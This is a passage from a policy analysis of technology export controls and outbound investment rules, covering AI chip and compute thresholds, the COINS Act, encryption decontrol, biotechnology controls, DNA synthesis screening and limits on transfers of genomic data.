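| EU criteria (2023) | All three criteria | Left to a later risk assessment |
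| EU outbound recommendation (2025) | Three named fields | Reviewers consider availability in the target country |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | It must be a key element of military capability | Members consider availability, control over exports and clear specification |

The EU first used its criteria to choose the areas, then told the officials assessing them to look for "chokepoints", Europe's lead over other countries, and links between European and foreign supply chains. The EU could therefore call an area critical without suggesting that a control would work. This becomes a problem when another government or a legislator treats such a list as a list of things to restrict.

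The COINS Act makes that mistake easy, because a finding of importance is enough to support a ban. One argument for this approach is that a government may not want its citizens' money and expertise to help build a rival's weapons, even if the rival could find both elsewhere. The European Commission wrote that "Union capital, expertise, and knowledge" should not fuel leaks of sensitive technology. This is a reasonable ground for banning investment in a missile factory, but a much weaker one for banning investment in a field where most companies make medicines, because most of the money blocked would not have funded weapons.

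### A checklist, applied to one AI chip

Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, identified three assumptions behind international export controls: that governments can know whom to control, that they can control the transfer of technology across borders, and that they can define the items. Each can be wrong. Together with the official tests, they suggest seven questions to put to any candidate:

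1. Whom should the control stop, and from doing what?
2. How much does the technology contribute to that?
3. Could the target buy an equivalent elsewhere or make one?
4. Can officials describe the item precisely enough for an exporter to recognise it?
5. Can the government stop people from moving the item, or access to it, across borders?
6. What would the control cost companies and researchers at home?
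7. Does another control already cover the item?

Nvidia's H200 processor is a useful test case because chip controls are the model for later extensions and the H200's status has changed often.

The aim of a control affects most of the other criteria for deciding whether a technology is sensitive. If the aim is to stop any country from designing nuclear weapons, the H200 chip is a poor target, since the United States designed its first thermonuclear weapons on computers far weaker than a modern phone. If the aim is to slow Chinese companies' development of leading AI models, the chip looks much more important. Training such a model takes so many processors that smuggling a few dozen into China makes little difference.

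Under that second aim, the H200 meets the importance criterion well because compute is linked to model performance. It meets the definition criterion even better because an exporter can quickly compare the chip's processing performance with the legal limit.

Foreign availability is the hardest criterion to assess. In 2022 Chinese companies had no good substitute for Nvidia's best chips. By 2026 Huawei and others were selling their own AI processors, and China's case-by-case licensing of H200 imports suggests that its government was not desperate for chips. But sellers would probably not have applied to ship millions of advanced chips to China if buyers there could get all the equivalent chips they wanted at home. Most likely, domestic chips are a partial substitute, and Beijing is willing to accept some delay to build up its own suppliers.

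American officials can stop a shipment of H200 chips at the border, but they have less control over who rents chips already abroad. The November 2026 rule on data centres will depend on exporters knowing and honestly reporting who a data centre's customers are.

A complete ban would have a substantial cost at home, because it would put billions of dollars of Nvidia's sales at risk and give Chinese chipmakers more customers. American buyers might gain, since they would face less competition for scarce chips. The US control does not duplicate the regimes for nuclear, chemical and biological items, which do not cover processors of this kind.

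Together, these answers support a licence requirement for the H200 more clearly than a ban. The chip matters and is easy to define, but the value of withholding it falls as Chinese alternatives improve. Officials can adjust a licensing policy accordingly. The case for a ban is stronger for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, where the gap between American and Chinese products is probably wider.

The answers to the checklist should not be added up into a score. A very dangerous pathogen might justify a control that only partly works, because even a delay could save lives. An unclear definition of the technology is harder to excuse, because exporters cannot comply if they cannot tell what the rule covers.

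### Broad criteria or narrow ones

The best argument for broad criteria is that military strength depends on civilian factories, engineers and laboratories. China has an official policy of "military-civil fusion" to make it easier for its military to draw on them. If a government controls only obvious military items, a rival may be able to use imported tools and foreign capital to build the industrial base for the next generation of weapons. The government may also be unable to tell in advance which parts of a new field will matter. The European Commission put quantum technology among its top four priorities while admitting that nobody could yet judge its full impact. If officials wait for proof of a military use, the rival may no longer need outside help by the time they act.

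Supporters of broad criteria also argue that dependence on a rival is a danger in itself, whatever the rival's military capabilities. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth metals and magnets, and some carmakers had to pause production. The European Commission now treats a dependency as high-risk if, for example, a single foreign country controls 60 per cent or more of the EU's supply, or if a country has already used such a dependency as a weapon. By that standard, relying on a foreign country for an ordinary antibiotic could be a security concern.

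This is a good argument for paying attention to antibiotics but a weaker one for export controls or investment bans, because refusing to sell to a dominant foreign supplier does not create another supplier. Stockpiles, subsidies and purchasing rules address the problem more directly. An investment ban helps only if the country's own investors are financing foreign capacity on which it will later depend, and that capacity would not be built without their money.

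The case for narrow criteria is usually summed up as "small yard, high fence", a phrase that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used to describe the chip controls. It means guarding a few technologies strictly and leaving ordinary trade alone. A short list is easier to enforce, because licensing officers and customs inspectors have limited time and a long list spreads that time across thousands of harmless shipments. It is also easier for allies to accept. A control works better when every major supplier joins it, and allied governments are more willing to give up a few sales of an obviously dangerous item than to restrict a whole industry. Broad lists are also more likely to include things that a rival can buy elsewhere, as the comments on peptide synthesizers illustrate.

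The "small yard" slogan gives little guidance on which technologies to control. Under the administration that used it, the chip controls grew from rules aimed at China in 2022 to a plan for worldwide licensing in January 2025. Each expansion addressed a real gap in the previous rules. Narrow criteria need a rule for when to stop adding controls as much as broad ones do, and the slogan does not provide one.

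The two sides disagree mainly about whether a rival's strength depends on a few inputs that it cannot easily replace. If it does, as with the most advanced lithography machines, a narrow control can be very effective. If it depends instead on the country's general wealth and skill, a government would have to cut off most trade to have a noticeable effect. The broad argument for bans, that a technology strengthens a rival's army, would therefore justify restricting too much, because it also applies to steel, food and universities.

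A broad test works better as a reason to gather information than as a reason to ban a technology. Monitoring too many technologies mostly creates unnecessary paperwork, while banning too many harms trade, research and relations with allies. A sensible system would use a broad test to decide what to monitor and a much stricter one to decide what to ban, and would require evidence about foreign availability before moving a technology from one group to the other. The European Union has come close to this, perhaps partly by accident. The COINS Act has two tiers that could serve the same purpose, but Congress used the same word, "enable", in the test for both.

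## Writing the entry: thresholds, tiers and removal

The COINS Act applies the same loose test to the technologies the Treasury bans and to those it only asks investors to report, so the effect of each entry depends heavily on how officials write it. They have to decide what the entry covers, what happens to the deals it covers, which deals are exempt, and when to review it. US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the final rule behind the current programme, cites the fact that investors have to apply the wording themselves as a reason for using numerical cut-offs.

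If an entry is worded unclearly, many investors will avoid deals that are probably legal. An investor who misjudges the entry risks a fine of about $378,000 or twice the value of the deal, and may have to sell the stake, according to Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025).

### Four ways to say what an entry covers

A technical limit applies to a measurable property, so an investor can check it against a data sheet without guessing at motives. The current outbound rule, for example, bans investment in a Chinese company that makes flash memory chips with 128 or more layers. But engineers can design around such a limit. The October 2022 chip controls applied to powerful processors that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which matched the processing power of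 its A100 but had a link speed of only 400 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test a year later. It also added a measure of processing power per square millimetre, because companies could otherwise wire together many small chips to match a restricted one, according to Compute Law Blog. A cluster of new products just under a limit is a sign that officials are measuring the wrong property.

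An end-use definition covers a technology only if the company intends it for a particular use. The current rule takes this approach to quantum sensors, which might help to find a buried water main or a submarine. The ban applies only if the company designs or intends the sensor for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. This test is weak because it applies when the deal closes. A start-up could sincerely plan to sell to water companies, take American money, and win its first navy contract two years later. Officials would not learn that the rule had missed the company until it appeared among the navy's suppliers.

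Naming companies makes an entry easy to check, since investors only have to search a list. The proposal would ban otherwise reportable deals involving companies on the Pentagon's 1260H list, and Rhodium Group notes that the ban would extend to their affiliates and subsidiaries. But companies can reorganise or move. The Treasury struggled to justify its review of an investment by the American venture firm Benchmark in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved its legal home to Singapore. Under the proposal, where a company mainly does business would also count, whatever its formal headquarters. Congress has authorised a public database of covered companies, but the Treasury does not plan to publish one for now, according to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment* (2026).

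The remaining option is to cover a whole field. Inside BCI, a trade publication, contrasts the quantum sensor entry with the one proposed for brain-computer interfaces, which has no technical limit and no end-use test. A company therefore could not avoid the control by staying under a threshold or hiding its intentions. But the entry would also burden people the drafters may not have had in mind, such as an investor in a headset for stroke patients.

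Officials can combine these methods. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips uses a processing threshold, the location of the customer's headquarters and an exemption for recommender systems. The combination is more precise than any one of them alone, but interpreting it requires a specialist lawyer.

### The numbers for AI and supercomputers

The current outbound rule uses both technical limits and end-use tests in its AI entry, but only technical limits in its supercomputer entry. The law firm Pillsbury describes both entries in a comparison of the rule with the COINS Act.

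| | Banned | Reportable |
|---|---|---|
| AI, by training compute | More than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations |
| AI, by use | Designed exclusively, or intended, for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Otherwise designed for those uses, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots |
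| Supercomputers | At least 100 double-precision or 200 single-precision petaflops within 41,600 cubic feet | None |

The figure 10^25 refers to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An Nvidia H200 chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice, 3,000 chips will perform 10^25 operations in a little over three months.

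A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. Double precision means calculating with 64-bit numbers. Many scientific and weapons simulations need it, but AI training can usually use 16 bits or fewer. The volume limit, roughly the size of a basketball court with a ten-foot ceiling, distinguishes one tightly connected machine from a scattered collection of computers. Builders can avoid the control by spreading the machine over a larger hall and accepting slower connections.

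The Commerce Department adopted the same definition of a supercomputer for export controls in October 2022, when only a handful of publicly known machines reached it. The definition once picked out national laboratories but now also covers fairly ordinary commercial data centres. By Nvidia's specifications, about 3,000 H200s reach the single-precision limit. The Amazon cluster described earlier had 20,000 chips of the previous model, which has the same single-precision speed.

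### How a threshold ages

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and then quadruples its training compute each year, matching the six-month doubling time that Sastry and colleagues reported for notable AI systems. After *t* years, the developer's newest model uses 10^24 × 4^*t* operations. It reaches the 10^25 limit when 4^*t* = 10, so *t* = log 10 ÷ log 4, or about 1.7 years. A developer starting at the reporting threshold of 10^23 would reach the limit in 3.3 years.

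At this pace, training compute grows about sevenfold in the roughly 17 months the Treasury took to put the current rule into force. Officials were unsure where to set the first threshold. In their 2024 draft, they considered reporting thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25, according to LexBlog, a range equal to more than three years of growth. They chose the lowest. Two months after the Treasury published its final rule, the Commerce Department set a limit of 10^26 for its short-lived control on model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that the department considered training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance.

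As compute grows, more and more ordinary models exceed a fixed limit, while better methods let capable models stay under it. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a system that once took 10^25 operations to train would take 10^24 after 3.3 years. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model a week before the outbound rule took effect. Based on the model size and amount of training data that DeepSeek published, training V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. V3 was one of the strongest openly available models, yet under the compute limit alone, an American fund could have invested in DeepSeek after filing a report.

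How to update a threshold depends on its purpose. A government that wants to keep a rival some years behind could let the threshold rise with the leading models, for instance by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the government wants to prevent a specific danger, such as help with making a weapon, the threshold should stay where it is or fall, because a dangerous model does not become safer when other developers train bigger ones.

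### The flat ban on AI investment

According to WilmerHale, the Treasury's October 2026 proposal replaces these limits and tests with a flat ban on investing in Chinese developers of any "super intelligence system", the Trump administration's term for AI. Rhodium Group attributes the change to a recognition that AI is moving too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The current rule left "the control of robotic systems" undefined. The new definition covers agent software, industrial and humanoid robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

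A flat ban is easier for investors to apply than a compute threshold. Investors can rarely check independently how much compute a company used, so they depend on the company's own figures. They can much more easily find out whether it develops AI. Supporters also think the old approach underestimated how much money contributes to military power. Capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can", Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press.

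The main objection is that the ban is too broad. The current rule's definition of an AI system, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, already includes software that operates "in whole or in part" using a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. This did little harm while compute limits and end-use tests narrowed the entry. Under a flat ban with a similar definition, a Chinese supermarket chain could be off limits for building a program to forecast milk sales. In 2024 the Treasury said it was not trying to cover AI with purely commercial or civilian uses.

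The supermarket would be covered even though forecasting is a tiny part of its business. In 2024, commenters asked the Treasury to set a minimum level of activity, but it refused and decided that "any amount" of a covered activity was enough. It argued that a minimum would be hard to administer, and that an American investor's contacts and advice could help a young company's smallest project grow quickly. It also pointed out that its definitions of covered activities were "narrow and precise". The AI definition would no longer be so, which makes the case for a minimum stronger now.

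Before the proposal came out, the Congressional Research Service noted that some American business groups worry that foreign firms will take any business in China that American firms have to give up. A broad ban increases that risk because it blocks more investments that European or Gulf investors could make instead.

The ageing of a threshold is a good reason to revise it, which the COINS Act lets the Treasury do by regulation, but a weaker reason to abolish the reporting tier for AI. If the old limit had been left unchanged, growth in compute would have pushed most new models over it within several years, so the flat ban brings that result forward. DeepSeek's efficiency is the better argument for dropping the limit, but it supports a broader ban on leading developers more than a ban on the supermarket.

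### Choosing between a ban, a licence and a duty to notify

A ban makes sense when officials already know that nearly all the deals it covers would be harmful. It takes little work to run because nobody has to examine the harmless deals. If many investors have convincing reasons for requesting national-interest exemptions, the ban is probably too broad.

A licence lets officials distinguish between deals and change their minds without rewriting the entry. The Commerce Department did this in January 2026, when it began to consider applications to sell H200s to China case by case. But licensing requires staff. One bill would have created a case-by-case review of outbound investment, but the COINS Act did not include it. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the outbound programme, while the Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new employees, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s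 ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The Act does require a process for giving investors non-binding feedback on a planned deal if they ask for it, but Skadden expects the process to be narrow.

The approval rate is a useful check on a licensing system. If officials approve almost every application, a duty to notify would give them the same information with less delay. If they refuse almost every application, a ban would save everyone time.

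A duty to notify does not block a deal, and investors can file up to 30 days after closing. The Treasury wrote in 2024 that it expected notifications to show trends and capital flows and to inform later policy. The reporting tier is therefore a way to learn about a field before banning investment in it. But deals go ahead while officials learn, and investors who expect a ban may hurry to close theirs. That risk may be too great for a technology where one transfer of know-how could help someone make a weapon, though in most commercial fields a year or two of information probably justifies waiting to impose a ban.

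### What 100 notifications can show

The U.S. Treasury Department had received roughly 100 notifications by October 2026, or about five a month. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, and individual investors and entrepreneurs. They show that some investors know about the rule and follow it, and that some American money was still going into Chinese semiconductor and AI companies.

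The number of notifications is a poor guide to how much money was involved. All of them concerned semiconductors and AI because the rule has no reporting tier for quantum technology or supercomputers, so the lack of notifications in those two fields is not evidence that Americans had lost interest in them. The count also leaves out banned deals that investors abandoned, purchases of listed shares and other exempt deals, and anything that investors failed to report. Two funds that join the same financing round may each file a notification, so the same round can be counted twice. Because investors reported nothing before 2025, officials cannot use the count to tell whether the rule reduced investment.

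The Treasury could estimate how many deals go unreported. The COINS Act directs it to set up a formal programme to look for them. Suppose officials search commercial databases and find 40 deals that investors should have reported, 20 of which match notifications. That would suggest investors report about half of such deals, so 100 notified deals would imply about 200 in total. This method, which ecologists use to count fish, works only if the search does not favour the deals that investors tend to report. Large deals by well-known funds are probably more likely to appear in both the databases and the notifications, in which case the true total would be higher than the estimate.

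Officials could publish such an estimate and the total value of the notified deals without naming any investor. Both figures would be more useful than the raw count for deciding whether the flat AI ban is worth its cost.

### Exceptions

Exceptions should follow from the reason for the control. The Treasury is mainly concerned about the contacts, advice and reputation that American investors bring with their money. A pension fund with a small stake in a listed Chinese chipmaker does not advise the company's managers, so the Treasury exempts purchases of publicly traded shares, provided that the buyer gets no special rights such as a board seat. It also exempts passive commitments of $2 million or less to foreign funds.

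The Congressional Research Service has asked whether passive investment might still help China to develop dual-use technology. It probably does somewhat, because demand for a company's shares makes it cheaper for the company to raise money. But American buyers of listed shares are easier to replace than an experienced venture investor, so the exception fits the Treasury's concern reasonably well. A sudden rise in commitments of just under $2 million would suggest that investors were abusing the smaller exemption.

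The proposal would also exempt deals below $50,000, but only reportable deals, not banned ones, according to Inside BCI. This is a sensible way to reduce paperwork, but the flat ban would still apply to small deals. An American who puts $10,000 into a friend's AI start-up in Shenzhen would break the law, while someone who invests $40,000 in a maker of ordinary chips would not have to file a form.

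### Getting an entry off the list

The COINS Act expires in December 2032, which will force Congress to look at the programme again. But legislators will probably vote on the whole Act at once, without anyone having to defend each entry. The date also has little to do with how fast the technologies change. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will increase about 3,000-fold between the March 2027 deadline for the new rules and the Act's expiry.

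Officials could instead use the same arithmetic to give each entry its own review date. If a technology improves by a factor of *g* each year, and a limit stops being useful after a *k*-fold improvement, the limit lasts log *k* ÷ log *g* years. If *k* is 10, a limit on training compute lasts 1.7 years, and a limit on a machine that improves by 20 per cent a year lasts more than 12.

If an entry stays in force when officials miss its review date, the review can easily become a formality. If the entry lapses instead, the people who want to keep it have to make their case. Lapsing is a sensible default for an entry meant to slow a rival's industry, but it is too risky for one that covers a pathogen or a bomb component.

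Companies can start the process themselves by filing a foreign-availability petition, a long-standing procedure in the Commerce Department's export regulations. The company submits evidence that a controlled item is available from a foreign source, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. SEMI, a trade association for makers of chip equipment, used this procedure for machines that etch circuit patterns into silicon. In 2015 Commerce agreed that China had its own source of comparable machines and removed the control. In October 2023 the department controlled some etching machines again as part of its wider effort to restrict Chinese chipmaking.

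The outbound investment programme has no such procedure. An equivalent would let an investor show that a Chinese company could easily get the same money and equally good advice from investors elsewhere.

Encryption software is the best-known case of an item that a government largely decontrolled. Until 1996 the United States kept most encryption software on its Munitions List, alongside weapons. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The 40-bit threshold became badly outdated. In January 1997, when it was still the limit for free export, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using a network of about 250 computers.

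Foreign suppliers, meanwhile, sold stronger encryption. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies lobbied for looser controls, and civil-liberties groups backed a plaintiff who argued in court that source code is a form of speech.

The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, and Commerce allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the company promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover them. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In January 2000 Commerce allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries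 after a one-time review, and let programmers publish source code online if they notified the government.

Strong encryption never entirely left the list. Some products still need a review or a licence, and until 2021 programmers who published ordinary open-source encryption code had to notify the government by email.

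## Where biotechnology could be controlled

Biotechnology has no single input that matters as much as advanced chips do to AI. Drug developers need cells, chemicals, measuring instruments, synthetic DNA, data and skilled staff, and they can usually find each in several countries. Officials have therefore tried controls at many points, first on pathogens and fermenters, and more recently on software, laboratory instruments, DNA orders, genomic records and AI models.

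Most of these controls are meant to prevent anyone from acquiring biological weapons. A few, starting with a US export rule of January 2025, are more like the chip controls and are meant to limit China's broader military and technological progress.

### The Australia Group's lists

In 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons with ingredients from Western companies, Australia called a meeting of exporting countries to compare their controls. That meeting grew into the Australia Group, which now has 42 member countries, plus the EU. China and Russia are not members, though China has had a similar list of controlled biological exports since 2002.

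The group is informal, with no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Its members agree on common lists by consensus, write them into their own laws and make their own licensing decisions. When one member refuses an export, it tells the others, and they consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This makes it harder for a refused customer to buy from a supplier in another member country.

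The biological lists name particular human, animal and plant pathogens, as well as toxins. They also cover equipment that could produce or handle these agents in quantity, such as larger fermenters and freeze-dryers. The pathogen entries do well on the checklist's test of clear definition, because an exporter knows whether a shipment contains a named bacterium. Equipment is harder to control because the same fermenter can make vaccines, enzymes or a weapon. Officials therefore have to judge the customer, and a licence suits that task better than a ban.

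Foreign availability is the controls' weak point, since many listed pathogens occur in nature and companies outside the Australia Group also make fermenters. The controls can still delay a weapons programme and alert governments to suspicious orders, but they do little against a state with its own laboratories. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report, reports that Britain and four other European countries concluded that Russia had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the toxin epibatidine. Britain now wants to work through the Australia Group on further controls on toxins, equipment and technologies, and has given the group papers on the risks from AI.

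### Software, marine toxins and peptide synthesizers

The United States used the Section 1758 process to make its first additions of the 2020s within this non-proliferation system. In October 2021 BIS put a licence requirement on software for nucleic acid assemblers, machines that build DNA from a digital sequence. Like encryption, such software is easy to copy, but BIS limited the requirement to software for machines already on the list, so it does not cover most of the free programs that biologists use to study and edit sequences. The Australia Group adopted the same control.

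In May 2022 BIS proposed adding four marine toxins to its export control list. The controls took effect in January 2023, after the Australia Group had agreed to control the toxins, and the same rule removed cholera toxin. A toxin is easy to add or remove because it is a single named substance, few companies trade in it, and officials don't have to set a threshold that will go out of date.

Peptide synthesizers were more contentious. The April 2023 proposal in the Federal Register would have covered machines that were at least partly automated, could make chains of more than 75 amino acids, and could produce a set quantity at a set purity in a single run. The length threshold would have exempted the most routine machines, which make shorter chains. BIS also promised to look into controls on the chemicals the machines use, although a commenter had pointed out that the main manufacturers were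 outside the United States.

The proposal would have affected American laboratories too. Under US export law, sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. BIS expected universities and biochemical firms to need licences before some foreign students and staff could work with the technology.

The main objection to US export controls on peptide synthesizers had been that customers would buy from Europe instead. In 2023, controls would mostly have moved sales from American to European companies. That objection became considerably weaker in September 2025, when the European Commission added peptide synthesizers to the EU's dual-use list. US controls could work much better once European exporters also need licences.

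### Laboratory instruments and the data they produce

In January 2025, BIS issued a different sort of control. The rule covers two kinds of instrument that do not make anything dangerous, because officials were worried about the data researchers collect with them.

To use a flow cytometer, researchers label cells with fluorescent dyes that stick to particular molecules. The machine passes the cells one at a time through a laser beam, and detectors measure the light from each. More detectors let the machine record more features at once. The rule covers machines with 26 or more detectors or channels, and those "specially designed" for spectral analysis, which captures a fuller range of colours from each cell. It treats cell sorters, which also separate the cells, in the same way.

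A mass spectrometer identifies molecules by their mass. The rule covers only liquid chromatography models, which first separate a sample into its components, and only those specially designed for "top-down" proteomics, the study of whole proteins. Most laboratories instead cut proteins into fragments and work out the originals from the pieces.

Both instruments help scientists develop drugs and study cancer. According to the rule's text on govinfo, they also generate large, high-quality datasets that a country of concern could use to train AI for military purposes. The purposes BIS listed were human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, synthetic materials inspired by biology, and "possibly biological weapons". BIS's *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) stated that evidence suggested certain countries were already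 trying to exploit such techniques for military advantage, but it did not describe the evidence.

BIS did not name China as the target, but exporters need no licence to sell to a group of mostly allied countries, while applications to sell to China face a presumption of refusal. *New U.S. Export Controls Seek to Prevent China From Weaponizing Biotech* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, read the rule as an effort to stop China from using commercial biotechnology to build up its military. The rule exempts instruments that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised as medical devices, but BIS still expected about 1,170 more licences a year, compared with 40 for the peptide synthesizers.

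The US-China Business Council, which represents more than 270 American companies that do business in China, asked BIS to suspend the rule. In its comment, USCBC (2025) pointed out that one Chinese company already advertised a spectral cytometer with 64 channels and another one with 38. It added that American makers of mass spectrometers compete with companies that manufacture in Singapore, Britain and the EU, where the US licence requirement would not apply. It also asked for an exemption for hospitals and medical research, and for confirmation that American companies could still service and upgrade machines they had already sold.

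The council's members have an interest in selling to China, and a channel count in a brochure does not prove that a machine is as accurate or reliable as an American one. In the council's member survey, 43 per cent of companies said US export controls had affected them, and 48 per cent of those, or about a fifth of all respondents, had lost sales to Chinese competitors. The survey covered every industry, so it cannot show what happened to instrument makers. The two Chinese products are better evidence, and they suggest that BIS set its threshold at a level Chinese companies had already passed.

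BIS could have answered some of these points before acting. It had twice asked for comments on peptide synthesizers. But it put the instrument rule into force on the day of publication, four days before President Biden left office, and invited comments afterwards. BIS does not appear to have repealed or finalized the rule since. An interim final rule stays in force until the agency changes it, so exporters probably still needed licences in late 2026.

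The number of detectors meets the checklist's criterion of a clear definition, but "specially designed" is less clear because it depends partly on why a manufacturer gave a machine its features. The contribution criterion is the bigger problem. For the control to work, Chinese laboratories would have to collect noticeably worse data without these machines, the worse data would have to weaken their AI models, and the weaker models would have to hold back a military project. At each step they could substitute something else, such as a cytometer with fewer detectors, a public dataset or a European spectrometer. They can also keep using the American instruments they already own.

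### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists who need a piece of DNA usually send its sequence to a company that makes it. Before making it, a careful company compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer is a genuine researcher. If something looks wrong, staff ask questions, refuse the order or report it. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls this step "a critical point of control" because it turns a digital design into physical material.

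Screening orders for synthetic DNA reaches further than export controls because it applies to domestic customers as well as foreign ones, but its legal basis is weaker. In late 2026, neither the United States nor Britain nor the EU required every seller to screen its orders.

**United States.** The government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and the industry turned it into standards, which companies updated in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to the first real requirement. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, named for the White House science office, required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from companies that screened orders.

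President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and in May he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House to ask whether it had done so. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027.

The new policy still applies only to buyers with federal life-science funding, but it has better means of enforcement. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, using screening that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. A typical bacterial gene is about 1,000 nucleotides long, so the policy covers fragments much shorter than a gene. Suppliers must also check who is buying, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy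 for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework, whereas the government will now publish a list of approved suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for funding for up to five years.

A company that sells only to private customers can ignore the U.S. DNA screening policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* also points out that a later administration could revise the policy and that NIST's work depends on funding. Two bipartisan bills would go further. The Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would require the Commerce Department to write binding security rules for DNA synthesis. If Congress does not pass the bills before its term ends in early January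 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

**Britain** has only guidance on screening. *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), published by DSIT, then the science ministry, sets "baseline expectations" for buyers and sellers. In July 2026 the government planned to decide within a year whether to make screening a legal duty. Ministers were considering amending existing law to do this, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

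**The EU** would go furthest. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would impose screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The proposal, published by the Council of the EU, cites the member states' "divergent or absent" rules as a reason for acting. In June 2026, Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reports, ministers agreed on a companion directive, but not on the regulation that contains the screening rules. Those rules do not appear to have become law since.

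Unlike most companies facing a technology control, the large American DNA makers have asked for one. Their leaders signed an open letter calling for mandatory DNA synthesis screening, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their position makes commercial sense because a company that screens pays the full cost of a benefit everyone shares, and a competitor that skips the checks can charge less. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, welcomes the industry's support but warns of regulatory capture, which here could mean large companies shaping the rules to suit themselves.

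*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), an article from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, proposes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened and 90 per cent of those caught a given sequence, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have a 72 per cent chance of being caught. A chip control that stopped the same share of shipments would probably slow a rival's AI industry, but that rate is much less reassuring when a single successful order could start an epidemic.

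Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to keep bad actors uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through, so that they cannot pick the weakest one. Reporting also makes repeated attempts risky, since a flagged order can reach the FBI under the new American policy. The hardest part is defining which genetic sequences are dangerous. Software can match a known sequence more reliably than it can judge a new one designed with AI, so NIST will have to keep testing the screening tools against new attempts.

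Hopkins argues that the US could spread screening abroad without a treaty by making it a condition of selling to American customers. This would not reach a foreign supplier that sells only in its home market.

Screening DNA orders does almost nothing to slow China's biotechnology industry. A Chinese drug company with a legitimate order would pass, as it should. If Washington instead told American suppliers to refuse all Chinese customers, those customers could buy from large Chinese DNA makers, and Chinese suppliers would have less reason to adopt American screening standards.

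### Human genomic data

The Justice Department's rule on sensitive data, in force since April 2025, applies when a deal involves records on more than a certain number of Americans.

| Type of data | Number of Americans |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 |
| Data on a person's proteins, gene activity or the chemical marks that regulate genes | More than 1,000 |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | More than 1,000 |
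| Personal health data | More than 10,000 |

The count includes all deals between the same parties over the previous 12 months, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by sending 90 genomes at a time. The rule still applies if the seller removes names or encrypts the records. An American hospital that follows government security requirements can still hire a Chinese-owned company to process health records, but it generally cannot give that company bulk genomic data, or blood and tissue samples from which the company could extract such data. The rule exempts federally funded research, data that regulators need to approve a medicine, and some clinical trials.

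The limit for genomes is so low because the rule mainly protects the people in the records. A genome identifies a person for life and reveals something about relatives. A foreign intelligence service could use it, for example, to confirm someone's identity or look for an illness they have kept secret. Even 100 genomes of soldiers or officials might be very useful for this.

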